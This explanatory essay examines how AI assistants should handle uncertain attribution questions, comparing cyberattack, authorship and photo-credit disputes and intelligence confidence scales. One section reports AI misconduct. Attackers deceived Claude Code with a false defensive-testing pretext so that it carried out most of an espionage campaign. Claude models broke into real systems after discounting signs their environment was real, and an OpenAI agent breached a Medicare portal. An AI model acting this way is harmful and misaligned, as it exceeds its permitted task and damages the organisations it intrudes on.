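# How AI assistants should answer attribution questions that the evidence cannot settle

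## What an attribution question is, and when the evidence cannot settle it

Attribution means using evidence to say who did, wrote or made something. Security analysts attribute cyberattacks to groups of hackers, and forensic linguists attribute anonymous letters to writers. Provenance is where a text, quotation, image or file came from and what has happened to it since. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about both. These assistants are built on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Often the evidence does not point to a single answer, but the assistant still has to reply, and people disagree about what it should say. Naming the wrong person or group can seriously harm them, while refusing to answer can deny the user information that specialists would be willing to give.

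### Three cases

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but heat and electricity supplies continued. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted to destroy data and equipment and asked for no ransom.

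Specialists who studied the attack attributed it to different groups. The Slovak security company ESET examined DynoWiper, one of the "wipers" (programs that overwrite files beyond recovery), and attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that analysts commonly tie to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* named ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind the attack largely matched those of a different group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. In July 2026, Britain and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, a Russian security service separate from the GRU, according to the UK government's press release *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.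 The British list of aliases for Centre 16, as Holyrood magazine reported it, includes Static Tundra, so the governments' attribution fits CERT Polska's evidence from the servers better than ESET's evidence from the malware.

In the second case, which is invented but ordinary, an unsigned letter accusing a company's managers of fraud circulates among staff, who suspect a former colleague. One of them pastes the letter and some of the colleague's old emails into an assistant and asks whether the same person wrote both. Forensic linguists approach such questions through the idiolect, the fairly stable set of language habits that each person is supposed to have. The best-known success is the Unabomber's manifesto. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, recounts that twelve items, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", tied it to the writings of Ted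 Kaczynski. Many people use each of those phrases, so it was the combination that pointed to him. An analyst has far fewer chances to find such a combination in a one-page letter than in a long manifesto.

The third is a photograph, *The Terror of War*, often called "Napalm Girl", which shows children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam in 1972. For half a century the Associated Press (AP) credited it to its photographer Nick Út, but in January 2025 a documentary, *The Stringer*, credited another man, Nguyễn Thành Nghệ. World Press Photo, which had given the picture its prize, then investigated. Its *Authorship attribution suspended for ‘The Terror of War’* explains that it found "no conclusive evidence either way" and withdrew the credit without giving it to anyone else. AP ran its own review and kept Út's name in place, telling PetaPixel that its standards "require proof and certainty to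 remove a credit" (*World Press Photo Suspends Nick Ut’s Credit on ‘Napalm Girl’*, 2025). The two organisations largely agree on what the evidence shows but disagree on what to do when it is inconclusive.

### What "who did it" can mean

Some people who disagree about attribution are answering different questions. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three: which machine was used, which person was at the keys, and which party bears ultimate responsibility. In his example, George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer through a hijacked computer in Arkansas, whose owner, Karen, knows nothing about it. George belongs to a Russian crime group. Its boss recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, who complained about the facility that was later attacked, though neither of them mentioned hacking. Karen's computer, George, the crime group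 and the Russian state are all possible answers. Choosing the Russian state would take more than facts, because someone has to decide how clear a hint must be to count as an order.

The Polish case shows that attribution at the machine level can be badly misleading on its own. One server that the attackers used also served a programming school for children in Vladivostok. ESET thinks the attackers had probably broken into the server, and nobody suspects the school.

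Security companies mostly attribute attacks to a threat actor, a level between the person and the state that Lin's scheme leaves out. A threat actor is a person or group behind attacks, often known only by a company's label for tools, servers and habits that repeatedly appear together. "Static Tundra did it" and "FSB Centre 16 did it" are therefore separate claims, and the second needs extra evidence about who is behind the label. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found some government statements that named individuals and others that gave only a group label.

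An attribution may also cover only part of an attack. ESET attributed only the data-wiping to Sandworm. It could not see how the attackers first got in, and said that another group might have gained access for Sandworm, as a group called UAC-0099 had done in Ukraine in 2025. If so, ESET and the governments could both be right. But CERT Polska traced the wiper-delivery connections to the Static Tundra infrastructure too, so the work does not divide neatly between two groups.

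A written text can be attributed at several levels, to the account that posted it, the person who typed it, or the ghostwriter or AI model that may have worded it. Mikros warns that analysts can no longer easily assume that one person wrote a text without a machine. If the former colleague supplied the accusations and a chatbot wrote the sentences, a comparison of styles could clear the colleague even though he or she is responsible for the letter. The photograph's authenticity is a separate question from its authorship. World Press Photo's *Investigative Analysis of the Authorship of The Terror of War Photograph* (2025) states that nobody doubts the picture is genuine, so part of its provenance is secure even though the photographer's identity is not.

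### Why the evidence runs out

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one suspect. The attackers in Poland spread DynoWiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets an administrator push settings or programs to every computer on a network. Sandworm often does the same, and ESET counted this towards a strong overlap with Sandworm's methods. The attribution chapter of CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* also notes the shared technique, but it adds that the script shared no source code with Sandworm's known tools, and it judges DynoWiper's similarity to earlier wipers "too low" for an attribution. Analysts generally prefer evidence of behaviour to evidence such as internet addresses because, as *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach* (Hussain and Petrova, 2026) explains, an attacker can swap an address or alter a file far more easily than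 change working habits. But several groups may share the same habit, even one that is hard to change.

The true author may also be missing from the list of candidates. A candidate set is closed if it is known to include the true author, and open if the author may be someone else. World Press Photo (2025) faced this problem with a photograph. "If limited to Út and Nghệ", it wrote, the visual and technical evidence leans towards Nghệ. But a third photographer, Huỳnh Công Phúc, appears in film footage closest to the spot from which someone took the picture. Methods that only rank candidates cannot detect that the true author is missing. Burrows's Delta, a standard measure in authorship work, compares how often a disputed text and each candidate's writings use very common words. One candidate will always come out nearest, even when the true author is not in the comparison. In the case of the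 letter, the user has supplied emails from one person, so that person will be the nearest match whatever the letter says.

Some evidence is a false flag, which a culprit plants to make someone else look responsible. It need not fool professionals. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that the aim can be to make the public doubt an attribution and so weaken the political will to respond. ESET reports that in a January 2024 attack in Ukraine, Sandworm disguised destruction as ordinary crime by having its wiper leave an image that looked like a ransom note, with a Bitcoin address that did not exist. Attackers can also forge smaller details. CERT Polska used DynoWiper's apparent build dates but warned that an attacker can easily fake them.

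Language models make it easier to imitate another author and to conceal who wrote something. In the studies that Mikros reviews, analysts could still tell a model's imitation of an author from the real thing, though newer models came closer to human writing. Concealment may be the bigger problem. The attackers on the Polish manufacturing company used a second wiper, which CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. This wiper has no distinctive features, and CERT Polska judged it useless for attribution.

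Finally, the decisive evidence may be lost or secret. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller heating plant the same morning. The staff first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance. The attackers had wrecked the controller they came in through, and a laboratory recovered nothing from it. The plant's operators then reset other controllers to get the turbine running again, which erased the logs. Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the attackers' route, using a mobile operator's records and a router whose old software happened to keep its event log through a factory reset.

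Secrecy is harder to work around. The British announcement named Centre 16 but gave no evidence. Governments have reason to withhold evidence, since publishing it can expose how they got it. Lin mentions reports that the United States traced the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea partly with monitoring it had already put in place. Readers who can't see such evidence can only decide how far to trust the government.

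### Nobody can settle it, or this assistant cannot

AP says the photograph raises "real questions that we may never be able to answer". AP, World Press Photo and the foundation behind the documentary's research have each examined the surviving material, and the question may be impossible to settle unless new evidence turns up.

The anonymous letter is different because an answer may well exist. Someone who checked the company's mail server might find it in ten minutes, but the assistant cannot answer because it has no access to the server. An assistant that has only a copy of DynoWiper is in much the same position. It has no network records or intelligence service, so it is in a weaker position than ESET, which could itself see only part of the attack.

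An assistant can overstate or understate the uncertainty. "Nobody knows who wrote it" is false if the IT department knows, and it may stop the user from asking them. "More analysis would identify the photographer" is overconfident, because more analysis may never do so. The right description can also change. In February 2026 it was fair to say that no government had publicly backed one of the rival names for the Polish attack with a formal joint attribution, but by August that was no longer true.

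### Where a model's answer comes from

A name in an assistant's reply can come from the model's training data (the text it learned from before some cut-off date), from material in the conversation, such as a log file or a letter that the user pasted in, or from a page the assistant found through a web search.

Suppose a user pastes in the code of DynoWiper, and the assistant replies that it resembles Sandworm's earlier wipers. The assistant may have compared the code with other code, or it may be repeating ESET's published conclusion, either remembered from training or just fetched. The user cannot tell which from the reply alone, since a model draws on its training and the conversation together and could write the same sentence in each case. Asking for reasons is of limited help, because the model can produce a plausible technical argument for a name it recalled. Links to search results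 are better, provided that the user opens them and checks that the pages support the claim.

The three kinds of answer deserve different amounts of trust. A remembered attribution may be out of date. For example, if a model's training ended in spring 2026, it could not have included the governments' statement in July. A user who has read ESET's article and then gets "Sandworm" from the assistant may also mistake the answer for independent confirmation, when the assistant is only repeating ESET's opinion. With the letter, the only name available may be the one the user typed in.

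### Likelihood, confidence and the possible replies

Intelligence analysts use "likelihood" to mean how probable it is that a judgement is true. They separately state their analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts an American intelligence scale, ties high confidence to sound argument and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources. By that definition, ESET's "medium confidence" describes how good its evidence and reasoning are, and the chance that Sandworm was responsible could be 60% or 85%.

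Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. About 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence should be true. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in the particular case. ESET relied on one when it argued that it knew of no other recently active group using wipers against targets in the European Union. When the base rate is low, even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. For example, a style test might always flag the true author and wrongly flag one innocent person in a hundred. In a company of 1,000 people, one of whom wrote the letter, it would flag the author and about ten others, so a match alone leaves roughly a one-in-eleven chance that the flagged person wrote it.

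An assistant that cannot settle an attribution question has five main replies open to it, and it can combine them:

- It can name the likeliest culprit and state a confidence, as ESET did with Sandworm.
- It can give probabilities across several suspects. For the Polish attack that would mean a figure for Static Tundra, one for Sandworm, one for the two working together and one for somebody not yet on anyone's list.
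- It can weigh the evidence without a verdict. CERT Polska did this with Sandworm, setting out the resemblances and their weaknesses and then saying that it could not determine whether the group took part.
- It can report what others have concluded, saying who they are and adding no judgement of its own.
- It can decline to pick an answer, which researchers who test language models call abstention. World Press Photo's suspended credit is close to this, although it published the names of the men it had considered.

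## The case for naming the likeliest culprit with a stated confidence

Investigators rarely have proof by the time someone has to act on their findings. A company that discovers an intruder must decide the same day which machines to disconnect and what else to search for, and the right choice depends on whether it faces a ransomware gang or a foreign spy service. Governments must identify an offender before they can arrest, sanction or retaliate. Rid and Buchanan (2014) warn in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that political events may move faster than the investigation. Intelligence agencies and many security companies therefore name the likeliest culprit and state how confident they are.

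If the analyst names nobody, someone else still has to decide, and will rely on their own guess, usually knowing less about the evidence. A stated confidence also lets different readers use the same name in different ways. The operator of a wind farm can act on a 60% chance that a particular group was responsible, because checking for that group's usual methods takes little effort if the guess is wrong. Hussain and Petrova note that even a probable attribution shows an organisation which adversaries matter most to it. A government considering retaliation needs much stronger evidence, and Davis proposes in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response. If the analyst withholds the name until the evidence could justify retaliation, the wind farm's operator won't know which group's methods to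 check for.

Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US intelligence analysts should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Sherman Kent, a pioneer of intelligence analysis, called estimates "the next best thing to knowing".

Naming may also discourage attackers. Lin points out that they cannot be sure of staying hidden, and that deterrence depends on this risk. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese group, APT1, in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days. But Rid and Buchanan also report that the attackers behind two other spying operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, withdrew after Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published reports that named no suspect and no country. Exposing an attacker's tools may cause much of this disruption without naming anyone. The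 better argument for naming is that it helps people choose a response.

### From technical traces to a name

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into layers. Technical specialists ask how the attackers got in, operational analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and senior analysts ask who was behind it and why. Uncertainty usually grows with each layer, because a log file can show how a program spread but rarely what its user wanted.

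Technical attribution starts with indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as an internet address, a malicious file or a familiar sequence of commands. An address is poor evidence of who was responsible. When floods of traffic hit Estonian websites in 2007, Estonia's prime minister appeared to accuse the Russian government because some of the traffic came from Russian government servers. An Estonian official later described the Russian government's involvement as only a possibility (Eichensehr, 2020).

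Analysts look next at the attackers' tools. Code can identify attackers if it is rare, but not if anyone can download it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because both contained modules that were not widely available. Servers and domain names can also link attacks, because groups reuse them to save money and effort. If the attackers rented a server, the company that owns it may have registration records.

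Attackers' behaviour, including their working hours, can suggest who they are. According to a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, their servers had little or no activity overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime, Shanghai time. A careful attacker can fake a schedule or plant foreign words in the code, so analysts mostly use such clues to support a suspicion they already have.

ODNI's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), as Eichensehr quotes it, credits "almost all" successful attributions to attackers' errors in hiding themselves. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the username "cpyy" from an intrusion to a man named Chen Ping. Chen had put photographs in an online album folder called "office", and details in them matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. No single clue would have been enough, but someone trying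 to frame the unit would have had to forge them all.

Victims and motive help to narrow the list of suspects. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while malware that searches for the word "NATO" suggests spies. Capability narrows the list further. Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to test it on, which few governments could have obtained. Motive is much less useful for telling apart two agencies of one state. Russia's GRU and FSB could both have wanted to damage Polish power plants, so Russian hostility to Poland doesn't help decide between them.

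The 2018 guide sorts the evidence under similar headings: tradecraft (the attackers' habits), infrastructure, malware, intent, and reports from outside sources. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* uses a slightly different list that separates the victim from what the attacker wanted. How an analyst combines the evidence matters more than the headings, and the companies' frameworks cover that in more detail.

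Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes the attribution method that the security company Trend Micro uses in 2026. Each type of evidence has a fixed score, with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly the evidence points to the actor. A single internet address gets D4, near the bottom, because strangers rent and reuse addresses. A custom-written program for loading malware gets A2. Fixed scores stop analysts from scoring a clue higher because it suits their theory.

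Trend Micro's analysts group related incidents before they name anyone. They might label a cluster of break-ins at government agencies SHADOW-EARTH-007, where "Earth" means espionage and the number is a serial number. This temporary label doesn't identify the attackers. The cluster gets a permanent name only after several kinds of evidence have proved consistent over time and a review board has agreed.

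Before the board decides, the analysts test rival explanations with a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. They build the best alternative account and look for evidence that would rule it out. If they find none, their confidence does not go up. For the Polish attack, the rivals might be Static Tundra alone, Sandworm alone, the two together, or a group imitating one of them. The use of Group Policy to spread the wiper fits all four, so it should count for little, however much it resembles Sandworm's past work. The servers count for more, because anyone who believes Sandworm acted alone has to explain why it used infrastructure that matches another group's.

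Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior officials probe the result and that, in serious cases, a second team repeat the whole analysis. They worry about preconceptions. In their invented example, Saudi investigators who traced an attack to local Shia activists might assume that Iran had ordered it, even if the evidence did not show that.

Hilt gives no figures for how often these methods produce the right name, and consistent scoring could make analysts agree on a wrong answer. Security companies also have commercial reasons to name someone. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2018), a paper from inside the industry, describes a "counterproductive obsession with attribution" caused partly by customers who are eager to accuse someone.

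### The two scales of Directive 203

The US directive on analytic standards is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. Analysts who put a likelihood into words must choose from two sets of terms, which share seven bands of probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
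| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0% and 100%. Some critics want analysts to give the number itself instead, but the bands at least keep a reader from taking "likely" to mean 90% when the writer meant 51%.

Analysts state how likely a claim is separately from their confidence in that estimate, which they usually rate as high, moderate or low. For example, anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If the evidence that Sandworm attacked a power plant came from one informant of unknown honesty, an analyst might call the attribution "likely" but with low confidence, because the next report could easily change the estimate.

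An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have high confidence that Sandworm probably did it" to mean that Sandworm is almost certainly responsible, or that it is only slightly more likely than not to be. The analyst should write that Sandworm probably did it, then say in a separate sentence how good the evidence is and why. The directive also asks analysts to explain the causes of uncertainty, consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, say what new evidence would change their view.

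ICD 203's weakness is that it never defined the confidence levels. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, made this criticism of the 2007 version in a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released under freedom of information law. That version required analysts to state a level of confidence but left each agency to work out what the levels meant. All the agencies stressed the quality of the sources, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The 2015 revision added the rule about separate sentences and listed things that confidence may depend on, but it still set no test for "high" or "moderate". The researchers reported that confusion continued and that most products seemed to default to "moderate".

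More fundamentally, they objected that the scales for probability and confidence can't be fully independent, because a justified estimate of probability already depends on good sources and sound reasoning. In their example, an analyst writes that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" but reports low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

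The 2018 attribution guide defines its confidence levels in language borrowed from the courts. High confidence means that the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anyone else. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but important information is missing. These definitions closely follow the three standards of proof that Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* lists for American courts. But a standard of proof largely sets how probable a claim must be, so the guide brings likelihood back into a scale that was supposed to exclude it.

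Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* defines high confidence differently again, requiring few gaps, few assumptions and a low potential for deception. "Moderate confidence" therefore means little until the reader knows whose scale it comes from, and an assistant that uses the phrase should explain it immediately. Governments mostly avoid the problem by not saying how certain they are, and Rupp and Paulus found only a few official attributions that gave a confidence level or a likelihood.

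### A bad answer, rewritten

Suppose that a user asks an assistant with web search, in late 2026, who attacked the Polish energy sites. A bad answer might run:

> We have high confidence that Sandworm, part of Russian military intelligence, probably carried out the attack. The malware matches Sandworm's earlier wipers, and only Russia had a motive.

This answer mixes the two scales in one sentence. It also merges a claim about a group with a claim about the agency behind it, and presents ESET's comparison of the malware as if the assistant had made it. The motive fits the FSB as well as it fits the GRU. Nothing in the answer would lead the user to suspect that Poland's own investigators and several governments point to someone else. A version that follows the directive might run:

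> The likeliest culprit is the group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, with a 55–80% chance that it carried out the attack, alone or with others. My confidence in this estimate is moderate because the sources are credible but disagree. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely match Static Tundra's. In July 2026, Britain and EU member states blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB, which Britain links to the same group, but the British announcement gave no evidence. ESET attributes the data-wiping to Sandworm, and Dragos names a group that overlaps with Sandworm. I relied on published reports and did not examine logs or malware. Evidence that Sandworm had supplied the wiper or used the same servers would change this estimate.

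An analyst who trusted the governments more might choose "very likely", and the user can see from the rewritten answer where the two would disagree. *Worked Examples*, an unsigned online manual by anpa1200, corrects an overclaimed attribution in much the same way, by separating what others have reported from what the analyst observed. Here the assistant has only others' reports. Agreement among them adds little if one company has simply adopted another's conclusion, so the assistant should check what evidence each company examined before raising its confidence.

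### How stated confidence has worked in practice

On 7 October 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Department of Homeland Security announced that the intelligence agencies were confident the Russian government was behind the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. They gave no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes. On 6 January 2017, ODNI published a fuller assessment along with *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"*, which explained how the agencies approach attribution.

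The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 US election. They also agreed that Russia had hoped to help Donald Trump win when it could, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in this, while the CIA and FBI had high confidence. Readers could see that the agencies were surer of who ran the campaign than of one of its aims. In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the analysts had genuinely disagreed. A CIA review released in 2025 argued that the judgement about helping Trump had not merited high confidence. Because the agencies had stated their confidence in each judgement separately, critics could challenge this one without disputing the hacking. But the confidence levels did not explain why the NSA was more cautious, and the public could not inspect the secret sources that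 might have shown why.

Olympic Destroyer is a harder case for this view. In February 2018 the malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, knocking out Wi-Fi and the official website. Security companies found clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia. One clue looked decisive. The program's Rich header, a hidden block of data that records the tools used to build it, exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

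Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header recorded a version of Microsoft's tools too old to have produced the code, so someone had copied the header from Lazarus's malware. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers from the GRU unit that analysts call Sandworm over a series of attacks that included this one.

An analyst who named Lazarus with moderate confidence in the first days of the Olympic case would have followed the rules and been wrong. Stating a confidence helps when evidence is missing, but it helps less when someone has planted evidence for analysts to find. Hilt ranks build details above internet addresses because they reflect how an attacker works, but the Olympic attackers forged a build detail. Russia had used disguise before. In 2015 a "Cyber Caliphate" claimed an attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde and posted Islamic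 State propaganda, and investigators later attributed the attack to Russia, as Eichensehr recounts. In the Olympic case, testing the alternatives exposed the forgery within about a month. Analysts who follow that example will not claim high confidence while a false flag remains plausible, and an assistant should be especially slow to repeat a name from the first week of an investigation.

In the third case, the investigator was an AI company. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The attackers used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. They told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI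 did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Security researchers soon objected to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so defenders had no addresses or files to search for. Anthropic also did not publish the evidence tying the group to the Chinese state. ORF America observes that such evidence is generally not public, and that accused governments exploit this. When NATO attributed an earlier campaign to China, a Chinese spokesperson dismissed the technical details as not "a complete chain of evidence".

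Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and their instructions to Claude, which no outsider could, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible, allows others to improve it and helps potential victims defend themselves. Anthropic's report provided few of those benefits. An outsider has good reason to believe the campaign took place, but almost no way to check the link to China. Assistants, including Anthropic's own Claude, should therefore report "high confidence" here as Anthropic's judgement and keep their own confidence lower.

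### When an AI agent breaks in and nobody ordered it

In the 2025 campaign, people picked the victims, so "Claude did it" would have been a poor answer. The 2026 intrusions are different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their environment was real. In a separate case that June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

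In Lin's terms, an investigator of the Claude cases could in principle find the machine, but no person was at the keyboard. The company that ran the test is the natural candidate for responsibility, although one could also argue for whoever misconfigured the test. "Claude broke in" fairly describes what happened, but it does not settle who should be held responsible.

These cases also weaken several of the usual clues. An AI agent has no regular working hours or native language to help identify its origin, and its choice of victim may have nothing to do with any government's interests. An investigator who finds a skilled intruder in a health database might reasonably suspect a spy service, but now also needs to consider an AI agent that went beyond its task. An assistant should do the same when a user pastes in logs from an unexplained intrusion.

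The victim of an attack has only the traces it left, so even a careful analysis could name the wrong kind of culprit until the model's developer shares any records that may settle the matter. An answer should therefore say which claim its confidence applies to. For example, it may be almost certain that a model sent the commands but much less certain whether a person intended the attack.

### What an assistant lacks

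The obvious objection is that an intelligence analyst's stated confidence is meaningful because of what supports it, and an assistant has little of that support. In particular, it has no secret sources. In 1998 American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies. They combined digital traces with intercepted communications, informants and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can gather enough kinds of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

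Other people also check intelligence analysts' work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence evaluates hundreds of finished reports, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and interviews hundreds of senior readers. It must report the results to Congress, and an ombudsman hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. An assistant answers one user in a private conversation, where an error may never be discovered.

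Defenders of naming can reply that the confidence scale exists for people with incomplete evidence. An assistant without secret sources should usually state a lower confidence, but a user can do more with "likely, low confidence" than with a refusal. Private companies lack spy agencies' secret sources too, yet Rid and Buchanan found that companies produced the most detailed public attributions. CrowdStrike identified the Shanghai headquarters from registration records, blogs and a photo album, which an assistant with web access could also search. Secret sources don't guarantee good judgement either. In 2002 the US agencies had many, but their assessment of Iraq's weapons was badly flawed, and they did not explain its confidence levels.

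This reply works well against the point about secret sources but less well against the point about review. After the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required outside checks on how analysts express uncertainty because it was not willing to rely on the analysts' own word. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a sample of its assistant's attributions, having specialists grade the reasoning, and comparing the names with what investigators later established. Without such a record, a user cannot know whether "moderate confidence" reflects the strength of the evidence or is just a phrase the model has learned to write. Developers would also need to test whether models can judge their own reliability at this task.

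The case for naming a culprit is strongest when specialists have already published their evidence and the user has to make a decision soon, as a wind farm's operator did after the Polish attack. It is weaker when a user pastes in a few log files that nobody else has examined. It mostly fails for the anonymous letter. The company loses little by waiting, since it can ask its IT department before it does anything, and a wrong name, even with "low confidence" attached, could ruin the former colleague's reputation or keep them from getting a new job.

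## The case for giving probabilities across several suspects

If an assistant says only that there is a 55–80% chance Static Tundra was responsible, it leaves 20–45% unassigned. Most of that could belong to Sandworm, or it could be spread over groups that nobody has considered. The difference matters to a wind farm operator, who can search the network for signs of Sandworm's usual methods but can take only general precautions against an unknown group. On this view, an assistant should give a probability for every explanation that is still plausible, including "someone else".

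For the Polish attack, an assistant might give 50% to Static Tundra alone, 20% to Static Tundra and Sandworm together, 15% to Sandworm alone and 15% to someone else. These figures are only illustrative. They are compatible with the single-name answer, since Static Tundra's total is 70%, but they also include a 35% chance that Sandworm was involved, which an answer naming only Static Tundra omits.

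*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which some participants saw one analysis from an AI agent and others saw several. Those who saw several gave extreme results much less weight, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all the analyses, but their uncertainty ranges hardly widened. A list of suspects may similarly improve a reader's best guess without making the reader much less sure of it.

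Supporters of numbers also argue that people read words such as "likely" in very different ways. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the report's author later blamed his own vague wording for a strategic blunder, the Bay of Pigs invasion.

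### Kent's table of odds

Sherman Kent had met the same problem ten years earlier at the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In March 1951 the office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

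Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. Their second table had five levels:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
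| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The table has gaps, so an analyst who gave something a 15% chance would have had no phrase for it. Kent also wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important matters whose odds they could not estimate, and to stop writing "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility".

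Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought a writer could convey only a general impression of such uncertain matters, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer defines it. Kent admitted this was true but said he deplored it.

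Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, and according to a CIA note on the essay, the attempt to quantify judgements "did not prevail". But the seven bands in Directive 203 are adapted from Kent's table. The poets were partly right that some words work well enough. Wark surveyed analysts for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also published in 1964, and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

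### The 1976 trial of percentages

In the early 1970s, Pentagon officials complained that intelligence reports gave conclusions without saying how uncertain they were. General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in May 1976, thought that analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the DIA tried it.

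From January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed percentages in some of its reports to show how likely each judgement was to be true. It also printed a letter, A, B or C, beside each percentage to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the agency's judgement, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and began to put percentages on all the major judgements in one series of reports, its Defense Intelligence Notices.

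The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio thinks it faded mainly because its supporters left. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary who had pushed for it, left in January 1977, and Wilson retired seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that the practice was feasible or useful. A 1977 CIA study, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found little demand for numbers. One DIA analyst later said that percentages "did not always work well" because some analysts had too little training and the agency did not consistently track how often its judgements proved right.

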